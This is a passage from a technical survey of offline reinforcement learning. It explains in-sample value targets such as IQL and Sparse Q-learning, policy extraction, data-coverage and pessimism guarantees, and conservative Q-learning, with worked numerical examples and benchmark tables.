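At $\tau = 0.5$, the target evaluates the behaviour policy. One-step methods also learn the behaviour policy's Q-values, using the recorded next action in each target, and then train a policy to prefer actions with high values. This is stable, but it improves the policy only once.

Suppose nine recorded runs go from a start S through a junction J to a dead end. A tenth run begins elsewhere, passes through J and reaches a goal worth 1. The data also contain an exit from S worth 0.3, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Under the behaviour policy, J is worth 0.1, so going from S to J is worth 0.09. A one-step method learns to head for the goal from J, but it takes the exit at S because it still uses the behaviour policy's value for J. A second round of improvement would raise the value of J to 1 and the value of moving there from S to 0.9. The agent would then go from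 S through J to the goal, joining the first half of one run to the second half of another.

IQL passes improved values backwards during training, but $\tau$ determines how much of the improvement reaches S. At $\tau = 0.9$, J is worth 0.5 and moving to it is worth 0.45, so the agent goes to J. At $\tau = 0.7$, moving to J is worth 0.19, so the agent takes the exit.

$\tau$ matters more on longer routes. In the earlier task with fifty correct actions in a row, each with a behaviour probability of 30%, the starting state is worth 0.61 under the optimal policy. IQL would value it at 0.19 with $\tau = 0.99$ and at 0.000006 with $\tau = 0.9$. An in-sample target can therefore greatly understate the value of a distant reward, much as an accumulating value penalty does.

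Kostrikov and colleagues compared one-step values with IQL in a U-shaped maze, using data from one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. Moving back from the goal, the one-step values fell almost to zero well before the start. IQL with $\tau = 0.95$ came close to the optimal values and produced a much better policy.

They also report D4RL scores, as do Garg and colleagues. The scores below are averaged separately over nine locomotion datasets, all six AntMaze datasets, and the four AntMaze datasets with medium or large mazes. Extreme Q-Learning appears twice, once with the same settings across each group of tasks and once with settings tuned for each dataset.

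| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Medium and large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 51.9 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Onestep RL | 76.1 | 20.9 | 0.1 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 | 36.4 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 | 57.1 |
| Extreme Q-Learning, shared settings | 80.6 | 64.3 | 57.4 |
| Extreme Q-Learning, tuned | 83.7 | 70.2 | 61.3 |

One improvement step is enough to match IQL on locomotion, where many of the recorded trajectories are already nearly optimal. In the larger mazes, where few or no trajectories are nearly optimal, the one-step method almost never reaches the goal. The one-step results come from different network and batch sizes, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points. The gap between IQL and Extreme Q-Learning with shared settings is much smaller, and on the mazes it could easily be noise.

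### Implicit value regularisation

The Gumbel loss follows from a KL penalty, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues did not derive the expectile loss from a penalty at all. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, show how to obtain in-sample losses from a whole family of behaviour penalties. They subtract $\alpha f(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s))$ from each reward, where $f(1) = 0$, $f$ is differentiable and $x f(x)$ is strictly convex. The best policy is then

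$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\max\Big\{g\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-U(s)}{\alpha}\Big),\,0\Big\},$$

where $g$ is the inverse of the derivative of $x f(x)$, and $U(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since every probability contains the factor $\pi_b$, their sum is an average over behaviour actions. The learner can therefore find $U$ by regression on recorded actions, without knowing $\pi_b$.

Choosing $f = \log$ gives the KL penalty. Then $g(y) = e^{y-1}$ and $V = U + \alpha$, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 becomes $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[e^{(Q-V)/\alpha}] = 1$, which is the condition behind the Gumbel loss. Xu and colleagues call the resulting method Exponential Q-learning (EQL). *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes it as equivalent to Extreme Q-Learning, and it has the same unstable exponentials.

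Choosing $f(x) = x - 1$ makes the penalty the $\chi^2$ divergence and gives Sparse Q-learning (SQL), by Xu and colleagues. Here $g$ is a straight line, so the loss contains no exponentials. Actions with low enough values get a probability of exactly zero, whereas in IQL every bad action keeps some weight and lowers $V$. Xu and colleagues report that this difference makes their methods more robust than IQL on noisy data.

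SQL includes a simplification that matters for its targets. To avoid training a third network, Xu and colleagues assume that the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_b$ averages 1 over the actions of $\pi^*$. That average is always above 1 unless the two policies are identical, so the simplified $V$ is too low. It satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\Big[\max\Big\{1 + \frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{2\alpha},\,0\Big\}\Big] = 1.$$

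If no action is bad enough to be cut off, the solution is the average Q-value under the behaviour policy, as in a one-step method. In the three-action example with the correct values and $\alpha = 0.5$, only C is cut off. SQL's policy takes B 72% of the time. Its exact regularised value is 11.02, but the simplified value is 10.60, barely above the behaviour policy's 10.59.

Xu and colleagues interpret $\tau$ in IQL as the strength of an implicit regulariser. This would explain why the best setting in practice is not the one that comes closest to the maximum Q-value. *AFU* (2024), a paper on online learning, tested IQL, SQL and EQL on a toy problem of recovering the highest Q-value in each state. The settings that recovered it best were not typical of those that work in offline learning.

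### The in-sample softmax

All these values depend on how often the behaviour policy takes each action. The in-sample softmax, described earlier, depends only on which actions are in the support. Xiao and colleagues rewrite its sum as an average over behaviour actions:

$$\sum_{a:\,\pi_b(a\mid s)>0} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\left[\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\right].$$

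Dividing by $\pi_b$ multiplies the weight of a recorded action with a probability of 5% by twenty, which offsets how rarely it appears in the data. The learner again needs an estimate of $\pi_b$, but only at recorded actions, so the density model does not have to extrapolate.

Their algorithm, InAC, uses this average to train the policy. But it trains $V$ on actions drawn from that policy, and these may not be in the data, so InAC's target is not strictly in-sample. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that $V$ may depend on out-of-distribution actions, particularly early in training, but expect the policy update to make such actions steadily rarer.

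One test of InAC, in a four-room gridworld, started all Q-values too high so that errors at actions missing from the data would do as much harm as possible. InAC found the same policy as a method that used exact counts to exclude every missing action. IQL did poorly when the data came mostly from bad behaviour, as expected from its dependence on action frequencies. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, InAC did significantly better than IQL on all four types of dataset, although the two were close on many individual tasks.

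### Where unseen actions return

IQL's target never evaluates $Q$ at an unseen action, but its value may still depend on such an action being available. If the data contain one action per state, a network that fitted every record exactly would set $V(s)$ to the Q-value of that action for any $\tau$. IQL can improve on the recorded actions only by blending the Q-values of similar states. This generalisation usually helps, but if an action is possible in one state and blocked by a wall in a neighbouring one, $V$ may include the action's value in both states.

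Unseen actions can also return when the learner extracts a policy. IQL uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of behaviour cloning that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Every action in this objective comes from the dataset. If the policy can represent any distribution, the solution is proportional to $\pi_b e^{\beta Q}$, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight $1/\beta$. This policy stays within the support of $\pi_b$ but, as with other distribution constraints, it may rarely take a good action that is uncommon in the data, even if the Q-values are perfect.

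Kostrikov and colleagues use a Gaussian policy, which can choose actions outside the support of the data. If all recorded actions are equally good, AWR reduces to behaviour cloning, and in the two-peaked example the policy's mean then falls in the gap between the peaks. The agent may therefore take actions that the data barely contain, even though its training never used them.

Another common way to extract a policy is to maximise $Q(s,\pi(s))$ with an added behaviour-cloning term. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists this method, known as DDPG+BC, as an alternative to AWR for IQL's values. DDPG+BC evaluates $Q$ at the policy's own actions, which may not appear in the data. In the three-action example, a weak cloning term would let the policy move to C because of its value of 40. But IQL's target does not use the policy, so the error would not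 spread to earlier states. The agent would choose badly in $s'$, but the value of reaching $s'$ would stay about right.

### Value learning compared with policy extraction

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) tested separately how value learning, policy extraction and the policy's generalisation to new states affect performance. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of value objective. Replacing AWR with DDPG+BC often substantially improved performance and scalability.

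This is likely because AWR can only reweight the recorded actions. If $\beta$ is small, it mostly copies the data, and if $\beta$ is large, a few records dominate the training. DDPG+BC also uses the slope of $Q$ around each action, which indicates how to improve that action. These gains therefore came from relaxing the in-sample rule in the policy update, where an error cannot enter the target.

The study also found that a large part of the remaining difficulty was poor generalisation to test-time states outside the data. In-sample targets do not directly address this. An agent that drifts slightly off a recorded path must act in a state for which it has no examples, even if its values along the path are accurate.

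Later work has continued to improve how the policy is learned. Omura and colleagues kept IQL's value learning, but their policy update shifts the recorded actions and so evaluates $Q$ at actions that may not be in the data. Their method averaged about 2 points more than IQL on locomotion, 6 more on the three kitchen datasets, and almost the same on AntMaze. They also tried training the values on the policy's own actions, as Wu and colleagues did, but could not get this to learn well on D4RL. Gao and colleagues criticise methods that learn in-sample values and choose among actions sampled from a diffusion model of the behaviour policy, because the model limits which actions the agent can take.

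The test-time search in ReBRAC-v2 extends the 2024 study's technique of moving the policy's chosen action one small step in the direction that raises its Q-value. Tarasov and Katzschmann compute their targets from the policy's own next actions, so a leading method on OGBench does not need in-sample targets. But larger systems still use IQL as a component. For example, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses it to estimate reward values.

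## Conditions under which regularised targets are accurate

The proof that regularised updates converge to a sensible fixed point assumed a known behaviour policy, a table of values and plenty of data on every supported action. A practical learner has none of these. Its targets can still be accurate, depending on the size of the penalty, what the data contain and what the network can represent.

### A penalty large enough for the error

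Suppose the highest Q-value among the well-recorded actions in $s'$ is $M$, and a doubtful action has an estimated behaviour probability $p$ and a learned value $Q$. By the inequality derived earlier, the regularised state value is at least $Q - \alpha\ln(1/p)$. If $Q$ exceeds $M$ by more than $\alpha\ln(1/p)$, the state value is above $M$ and the doubtful action largely determines the target. If that action is in fact about as good as the best well-recorded action, $Q - M$ is roughly the amount by which its value is overestimated.

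In the three-action example, C's learned value of 40 exceeds B's by 28, and $\ln(1/0.001)$ is 6.91, so C overtakes B when $\alpha$ falls below about $28/6.91 \approx 4.05$. At $\alpha = 2$ the target is 23.57, more than twice the correct 10.8. If the behaviour model gave C a probability of exactly zero instead of 0.001, the target at the same $\alpha$ would be 9.75, which is nearly 14 lower.

The threshold is gradual. If $V_0$ is the state value that the other actions alone would give, then

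$$V = V_0 + \alpha \ln\big(1 + p\,e^{(Q - V_0)/\alpha}\big).$$

When $Q$ exceeds $V_0$ by the threshold $\alpha\ln(1/p)$, the doubtful action adds $0.69\alpha$ to the state value. If $Q$ is $3\alpha$ below this threshold, the action adds only $0.05\alpha$. Well above the threshold, each further unit of error in $Q$ raises the state value by almost one unit.

The next table shows how small C's estimated probability must be to keep its penalised value below B's 12.

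| $\alpha$ | Largest safe probability for C |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1.4 trillion |

We cannot establish from an ordinary dataset that an action's probability is below one in a trillion. When the regularisation weight is small, the protection depends almost entirely on the tails of the fitted behaviour model.

With continuous actions, an error can also grow steadily with distance from the data. Suppose the behaviour policy is Gaussian and the true values are flat, but the network's values rise linearly by $m$ per standard deviation. The regularised state value is then too high by $m^2/(2\alpha)$, and the best regularised policy shifts $m/\alpha$ standard deviations from the centre of the behaviour policy. With $m = 3$, lowering $\alpha$ from 3 to 0.5 increases the shift from one standard deviation to six and the overestimate from 1.5 to 9.

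### Data that cover a good policy

A strong penalty can keep bad estimates out of the target, but it cannot supply missing information about good actions. Researchers measure coverage by comparing the dataset with a policy's occupancy $d^\pi(s,a)$, the share of its discounted time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of that pair in the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the concentrability coefficient $C^\pi$ as the smallest number for which

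$$d^\pi(s,a) \le C^\pi \mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Single-policy concentrability requires this coefficient to be finite for one good policy, usually an optimal one. All-policy concentrability requires a single finite bound on the coefficient that holds for every policy. If every policy in the three-action example spent the same share of time in $s'$ as the data do, the coefficient there would be 3.3 for a policy that always takes B and 1,000 for one that always takes C. If the data contained no C, all-policy concentrability would fail, but the policy that always takes B would be covered as well as before.

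The accuracy of a regularised target depends on how well the data cover the regularised optimal policy. This policy gives some probability to every action the reference policy takes, so the data must cover all of those actions in the states it visits. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, point out that the coverage coefficient is always finite in a finite problem when the reference policy also produced the data. It may not be finite when the penalty is towards some other policy, such as a pretrained language model.

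Fujimoto and colleagues worked out exactly which data suffice for accurate targets in deterministic environments. They first show that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the optimal values of a different problem, in which the transition probabilities are the recorded frequencies and an unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial Q-value. If an unrecorded action starts with a value of 40, it therefore keeps that value throughout training.

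In a deterministic environment, a policy's values are free of extrapolation error for every reward function if and only if the policy visits only recorded state-action pairs. Such a policy exists if the starting state is in the data and the dataset is "coherent", which means that every recorded next state either ends the episode or has a recorded action. Under these conditions, tabular BCQ converges to the best policy that uses only recorded pairs, which does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, a regularised target that takes $\pi_b$ from the recorded frequencies approaches BCQ's update rule.

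A dataset of whole trajectories is coherent, but a random 1% sample of its transitions usually is not, because many next states then have no recorded action. The data define no behaviour policy at those states, so a fitted model must extrapolate one from other states. In a stochastic environment, even a coherent dataset gives exact values only if the recorded frequencies equal the true transition probabilities for every state and action the policy visits, which may require infinitely many transitions.

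Kumar and colleagues allow for fitting errors too. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies the target may use, and $\delta(s,a)$ bounds the fitting error in every round, their bound for BEAR is

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[|V^{\pi_k}(s) - V^*(s)|\big] \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\delta(s,a)]\Big] + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}L(\Pi)\Big].$$

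The first term is the error from leaving the data. The coefficient $C(\Pi)$ grows as the permitted policies reach states that are rarer in the data, and the maximum selects the permitted actions with the worst fit. The second term is the loss from the restriction, where $L(\Pi)$ is the largest reduction the restriction can cause in one Bellman update with correct values. In the three-action example, forbidding C causes no loss, while forbidding B as well causes a loss of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Enlarging $\Pi$ raises the first term and lowers the second.

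The bound is a poor guide to the size of the error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the first term is 9,900. If rewards are at most 1, no return can exceed 100, yet a fitting error of 0.01 everywhere gives a bound of 99 even when $C(\Pi)$ is 1.

### A network that can fit every target

Even with good coverage, the Q-network must be able to represent the values it is trained to fit. Realisability is the condition that some setting of the network gives the correct values. Bellman completeness is the much stronger condition that the network can also represent the result of applying a Bellman update to any values it can represent. Without completeness, the network may be unable to fit a target computed from a wrong estimate, even with unlimited data. A bigger network may not fix this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes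 that a richer class of functions can violate completeness more severely, because the class must also contain the update of every function added to it.

The relevant update for regularised targets includes the behaviour policy. If two clinics treat similar patients with different drugs, the penalised values may change abruptly between patients whose true prospects are the same, and a smooth network will smooth out that change.

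Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show that when only realisability holds, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the horizon $H$. In their problem, the Q-values of every policy are exactly linear in $d$ known features, and the data cover all directions of the feature space equally well. These conditions would be ideal for ordinary regression, but any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value over $H$ steps.

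The construction has $H$ levels, each with $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. In an ordinary state, one action leads to the special state of the next level, and the other leads to the next ordinary state in the same column. The data include both actions in every ordinary state but no actions in special states. The features of a special state are a scaled sum of the ordinary states' features, which forces its value to be $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the corresponding ordinary value. With $d = 8$, this factor is 2, so any error doubles at each level.

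With ten levels, the special starting state has a value of 1 if the final rewards in the ordinary states average $1/1024$, and a value of 0 if they average 0. Each reward is $+1$ or $-1$, so telling a starting value of 1 from a starting value of 0 takes about a million samples with ten levels and about a trillion with twenty.

This dataset is not coherent in Fujimoto and colleagues' sense, since the special states occur as next states without any recorded action. A behaviour penalty would therefore have no recorded actions to compare against in those states. But Wang and colleagues also prove an exponential bound for data that come from a single policy, under a weaker assumption about which values are linear.

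Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, show that realisability is not sufficient even with all-policy concentrability. In their example, simplified here by leaving out discounting and scale, an agent chooses once between a safe option worth 3/8 and a gamble that leads to one of many intermediate states. These states give a reward of 1 a quarter of the time in one version of the problem and half the time in the other, so the gamble is the right choice only in the second version.

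The data also include intermediate states that the agent can never reach. Half of the intermediate states are reachable in the first version and a quarter in the second, so the rewarded outcome follows an eighth of the intermediate records in both. The unreachable states make the other frequencies match as well. To tell the versions apart, a learner must see the same intermediate state several times. The number of samples it needs therefore grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, even though the learner knows that one of only two value functions is correct and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16. A second theorem covers data that actual policies could have produced, where the number of samples needed is either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in the concentrability coefficient or the horizon.

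These results hold for any algorithm, so no penalty can avoid them if the aim is the highest reward. A large penalty makes the task easier by substituting a less demanding aim. The data in Foster and colleagues' problem contain the safe option and the gamble equally often, so a heavily regularised optimum chooses each about half the time in both versions. A learner can come close to this optimum without knowing which option is better, but it loses 1/16 in reward.

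Wang and colleagues' analysis of least-squares value estimation gives a better argument for staying near the data. Their bound on the squared error contains a product $C_1 C_2 \cdots C_H$, where each factor compares the features of the next actions in the targets with those of the recorded actions. Over 50 steps, the product is 117 if every factor is 1.1 and about $10^{15}$ if every factor is 2. When the data consist of whole trajectories from one policy, each factor is at most the largest ratio of the learned policy's probability for an action to the behaviour policy's. A penalty that keeps these ratios close to 1 therefore slows the growth of the error bound.

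### Enough records of each supported action

An action with a single record is in the support of the data, but one record gives little information about a random outcome. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example with one decision and no later states. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Even if the best action makes up more than 90% of the data, some rare action may have only one record, with a reward of 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward then takes that rare action. If there are enough rare actions, the learner's expected loss does not shrink as the dataset grows.

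Their remedy subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each average. For rewards between 0 and 1, $A$ actions, $n$ records of the action and a permitted failure probability $\eta$, the penalty is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2A/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

Using uncertain estimates at the low end of their plausible range is called pessimism. It depends on how many records an action has, whereas a behaviour penalty depends on the action's share of the records. In the earlier variant, C gives a reward of 100 one time in fifty and nothing otherwise. With three actions and $\eta = 0.05$, the penalties for always taking C are as follows.

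| Visits to $s'$ | Records of C | KL penalty, $\alpha = 5$ | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 34.5 | 155 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 34.5 | 1.5 |

If the only record of C shows the lucky 100, the KL penalty still leaves C at 65.5, far above B's 12, while the uncertainty penalty rules C out. With 10,000 records, the learner can estimate C's value accurately, but the KL penalty is just as large, so the learner would rarely take C even if it were the best action.

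Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend pessimism to decisions over many steps. Working backwards from the last step, their method estimates each Bellman update from the data and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$. The main requirement is that, with high probability, $\Gamma$ is at least as large as the error in the estimated update at every state and action. The learned policy's shortfall is then at most

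$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The proof requires that the penalised values never overestimate the true values. The learned policy's true value is then at least as high as its estimate. The estimate for an optimal policy is too low by at most $2\Gamma$ per step, and the learned policy's estimate is at least as high as that one, so the learned policy falls short of optimal by at most the total of these errors. The bound therefore depends only on the uncertainty along an optimal policy's path. Poor data about other actions do not weaken it, and the learned policy need not resemble the behaviour policy. In practice, a valid $\Gamma$ is hard to find. Jin and colleagues derive one for linear models, but deep networks have no comparably reliable formula.

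*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes a drawback of pessimism, which is that the policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high. When most of the data come from an expert, imitation can do better than pessimism. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' one-decision setting, suppose the best action makes up 80% of 100 records. Choosing the most common action then fails with a probability below one in a billion, while their guarantee for the pessimistic rule still allows a loss on the order of 0.1. A strong behaviour penalty is close to imitation, so it suits expert data well.

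### Familiar states when the policy runs

The penalty compares actions within each state, but a series of slightly unusual actions can lead to very unusual states. In the earlier task, which requires fifty correct actions in a row, the behaviour policy takes each correct action 30% of the time and so completes about one run in $10^{26}$. An agent with only a policy penalty would complete about 90% of its runs if its Q-values were correct. No realistic dataset of runs from the beginning could supply those values, because it would contain no data from the later states.

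A value penalty gives some protection here because it accumulates. Discounting is equivalent to stopping the run after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Under this interpretation, the discounted penalties add up to $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the learned policy's distribution over whole runs and the behaviour policy's. The same accumulation makes distant rewards hard to learn, and a value penalty cannot give the protection without this drawback.

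The protection is also limited. If the divergence between whole runs is 5, an event that happens in half of the learned policy's runs could still happen in as few as one in 90,000 runs in the data.

Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves a general guarantee for the regularised optimum when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Write $H$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$. An event with probability $q$ under the optimum has a probability of at least

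$$e^{-2.75H/\alpha}\, q^{\,1+6H/\alpha}$$

under the behaviour policy. With $\alpha = 6H$, an event that happens in 1% of the optimum's runs happens in at least one in 16,000 runs of the behaviour policy. With $\alpha = H$, the guaranteed probability is below $10^{-15}$, although no single action has become more than 2.7 times as likely.

These are worst cases, but some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Liu constructs chains of random transitions in which each successive state is rarer in the data relative to how often the optimum visits it. If transitions are deterministic and runs have a fixed length $H$, the optimum makes a complete run at most $e^{H/\alpha}$ times as likely as it is in the data, which is about 2.7 times when $\alpha = H$.

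For policies that avoid actions with a probability below $\epsilon$, Kumar and colleagues' bound on $C(\Pi)$ also divides by the data frequency of the rarest state those policies can reach. If that state makes up 0.1% of the data, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 98,000 times the coefficient for the behaviour policy itself. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore list reaching familiar states as a separate aim from choosing familiar actions. BCQ pursues the first aim indirectly by giving more weight to the lower of two value estimates, which tends to lower the value of states where the networks disagree.

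None of these guarantees applies if the agent starts in a state the dataset does not cover, or if the environment has changed since the data were collected.

### KL penalties with and without pessimism

A learner can subtract both kinds of penalty, and several papers from 2026 examine whether it needs both or only a KL penalty. They measure success by the regularised objective, for which learning can be unusually fast. A small error in the Q-values shifts the policy slightly from its optimum, and near an optimum the loss grows with the square of the shift. Reducing the loss tenfold therefore takes about ten times as much data, while ordinary offline learning needs about a hundred times as much.

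Hao and colleagues prove this faster rate for tabular Q-learning with a KL penalty and no pessimism, given single-policy concentrability. However, their bound on the data required contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\alpha}$, where $H$ is now the number of steps in an episode and rewards are at most 1. With ten steps, the factor is about 60,000 at $\alpha = 10$ and about $6 \times 10^{47}$ at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 110$ it is only 2.7, but then no action is more than about 10% likelier under the regularised optimum than under the reference policy, so there is little left to learn.

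The second method uses the target $r + V(s') - b_n$, where $V$ is the KL-regularised state value and $b_n$ is a pessimism penalty that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number $n$ of records of the state-action pair. The penalty removes the exponential factor from the bound on the data required. It keeps the learned values from exceeding the true ones, so the proof can avoid comparing the learned policy with the optimum step by step. The proof for the simpler method, which has no penalty, has to make that comparison, and the possible differences multiply. The exponential factor is part of an upper bound, so it does not show that the simpler method needs that much data.

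The theory of single decisions shows a similar pattern. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) summarises earlier results for the KL penalty used here. In those results, methods without pessimism reach the fast rate either if the data cover all policies or with a factor that can grow exponentially in $1/\alpha$. Pessimistic methods need only single-policy concentrability and have a polynomial factor. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses a pessimistic estimate of the rewards to obtain the best possible rates for small and large penalty weights.

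Liu proves that a KL penalty alone can fail. In the example, the behaviour policy chooses one main action half the time, and that action succeeds three-quarters of the time. Otherwise the policy chooses among many rare actions, which succeed only half the time. Each rare action appears about once in the data, so many of them have a perfect observed success rate.

A simplified example shows why the penalty does not help. The good outcome is worth 100, and each of 1,000 rare actions has one record. The main action is worth 75 and each rare action 50, but half of the rare actions appear to be worth 100. Each of these overestimated actions has a behaviour probability of 0.0005 and would overtake the main action on its own only if $\alpha$ were below 3.6. Their combined probability is 25%, so together they overtake it whenever $\alpha$ is below 36. At $\alpha = 10$, the learned policy chooses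 an overestimated action 86% of the time and earns 53.5 on average, less than the behaviour policy's 62.5. In the threshold $\alpha\ln(1/p)$, $p$ therefore has to be the combined probability of all the actions with similar overestimates.

In Liu's theorem, the loss is at least 9% of the largest possible discounted value when $\alpha$ is below roughly $H/\ln n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. The pessimistic version succeeds on the same problems. BDPO is a rough practical counterpart to the pessimistic version, because its target is also lower where its Q-networks disagree.

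Whether pessimism is needed at large penalty weights is still an open question. In one set of simulations with $\alpha = 8H$, the method without pessimism lost less than both pessimistic versions, though Liu did not design those problems to test the need for pessimism. Liu's sharpest guarantee for the pessimistic method requires $\alpha$ to be at least $1.4H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, this is a weight of 140, at which the optimal policy gives any action at most about twice its probability under the behaviour policy. A weaker guarantee holds for every weight. The constants in these guarantees are so large that, at the sample sizes in the simulations, the bounds exceed the loss from returning the behaviour policy.

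## Lowering the values of unseen actions directly

A behaviour penalty can outweigh a bad estimate, but the estimate itself stays in the Q-function. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that ReDS modifies, lowers the estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y(s,a))^2\big].$$

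The algorithm chooses the action distribution $\mu(a\mid s)$, which is usually the current policy, and $y$ is the ordinary Bellman target. The new term applies to Q-values in the current state $s$, including those of actions that don't appear in the data for that state, whereas a value penalty applies inside $y$ to the policy's choice in the next state $s'$.

With a table of values, the part of the loss that involves one action in state $s$ is $\alpha\mu Q + \frac{1}{2}\pi_b (Q-y)^2$. Its slope is $\alpha\mu + \pi_b(Q - y)$, and setting this to zero gives the update

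$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}.$$

The reduction is largest for actions that $\mu$ takes much more often than the data do. A second version of the loss also raises the values of recorded actions, by subtracting $\alpha$ times their average Q-value. The update then becomes

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the targets for the three actions in the running example equal their learned values, and $\mu$ is the earlier policy that takes A 45% of the time, B 29% and C 26%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one update gives these values:

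| Action | Target | $\mu/\pi_b$ | Lowering only | Lowering and raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.65 | 9.94 | 10.04 |
| B | 12 | 0.96 | 11.90 | 12.00 |
| C | 40 | 260 | 13.97 | 14.07 |

C's value falls by 26, while the values of A and B barely change. But each update starts again from the target. If the policy then moves away from C and takes it only 1% of the time, the ratio falls to 10 and C's value returns to 39.1.

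### Lower bounds

If the method only lowers values, the learned Q-values are at or below the policy's true Q-values for every action at every recorded state. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a fixed policy and a table of values, provided that $\mu$ takes only supported actions. Any positive $\alpha$ is enough if the targets have no sampling error. Otherwise, $\alpha$ must be large enough to outweigh that error, which shrinks as the data grow.

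Raising recorded actions removes the guarantee for individual actions, as A's value of 10.04 shows. When $\mu$ is the policy itself, however, the policy's average Q-value in each recorded state is still a lower bound on its true value, again if $\alpha$ is large enough for the sampling error. The average reduction in one update is $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} - 1\right) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}.$$

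This is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is never negative. It is 67.3 in the example, so the policy's average value falls by 6.73, from 18.39 to 11.65.

CQL is therefore closer to a regularised target than its loss makes it appear. For a fixed policy and a table of values, it gives the same state values as a regularised target with a $\chi^2$ penalty, the divergence used in Sparse Q-learning. CQL's Q-values differ only because they also include the penalty for the current action. Kumar and colleagues prove a matching result for the best policy, which maximises the return in the dataset's empirical model minus the accumulated $\chi^2$ penalty.

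With a neural network, the two methods differ more. CQL trains the network on actions missing from the dataset, and it needs only samples from the policy and the dataset, not a behaviour model. On expert Hopper data, Kumar and colleagues compared the values of recorded actions with the highest value among random actions. Under BEAR, which constrains only the policy, the random actions had higher values, the gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. Under CQL, the recorded actions generally had higher values.

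Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted values with actual returns on three Hopper datasets. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43 when it also raised the values of recorded actions, and by 23 to 157 when it did not. BEAR's predictions were too high by 4 to 1,399. CQL's larger underestimates fit Levine and colleagues' view that lowering values without raising any tends to make them far too low.

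### The log-sum-exp form

While the policy is changing, its own action probabilities are an awkward choice for $\mu$, as C's return to 39.1 illustrates. Kumar and colleagues instead choose the $\mu$ that maximises the average Q-value plus the entropy of $\mu$. That distribution is proportional to $e^{Q}$, and the extra term in the loss becomes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big].$$

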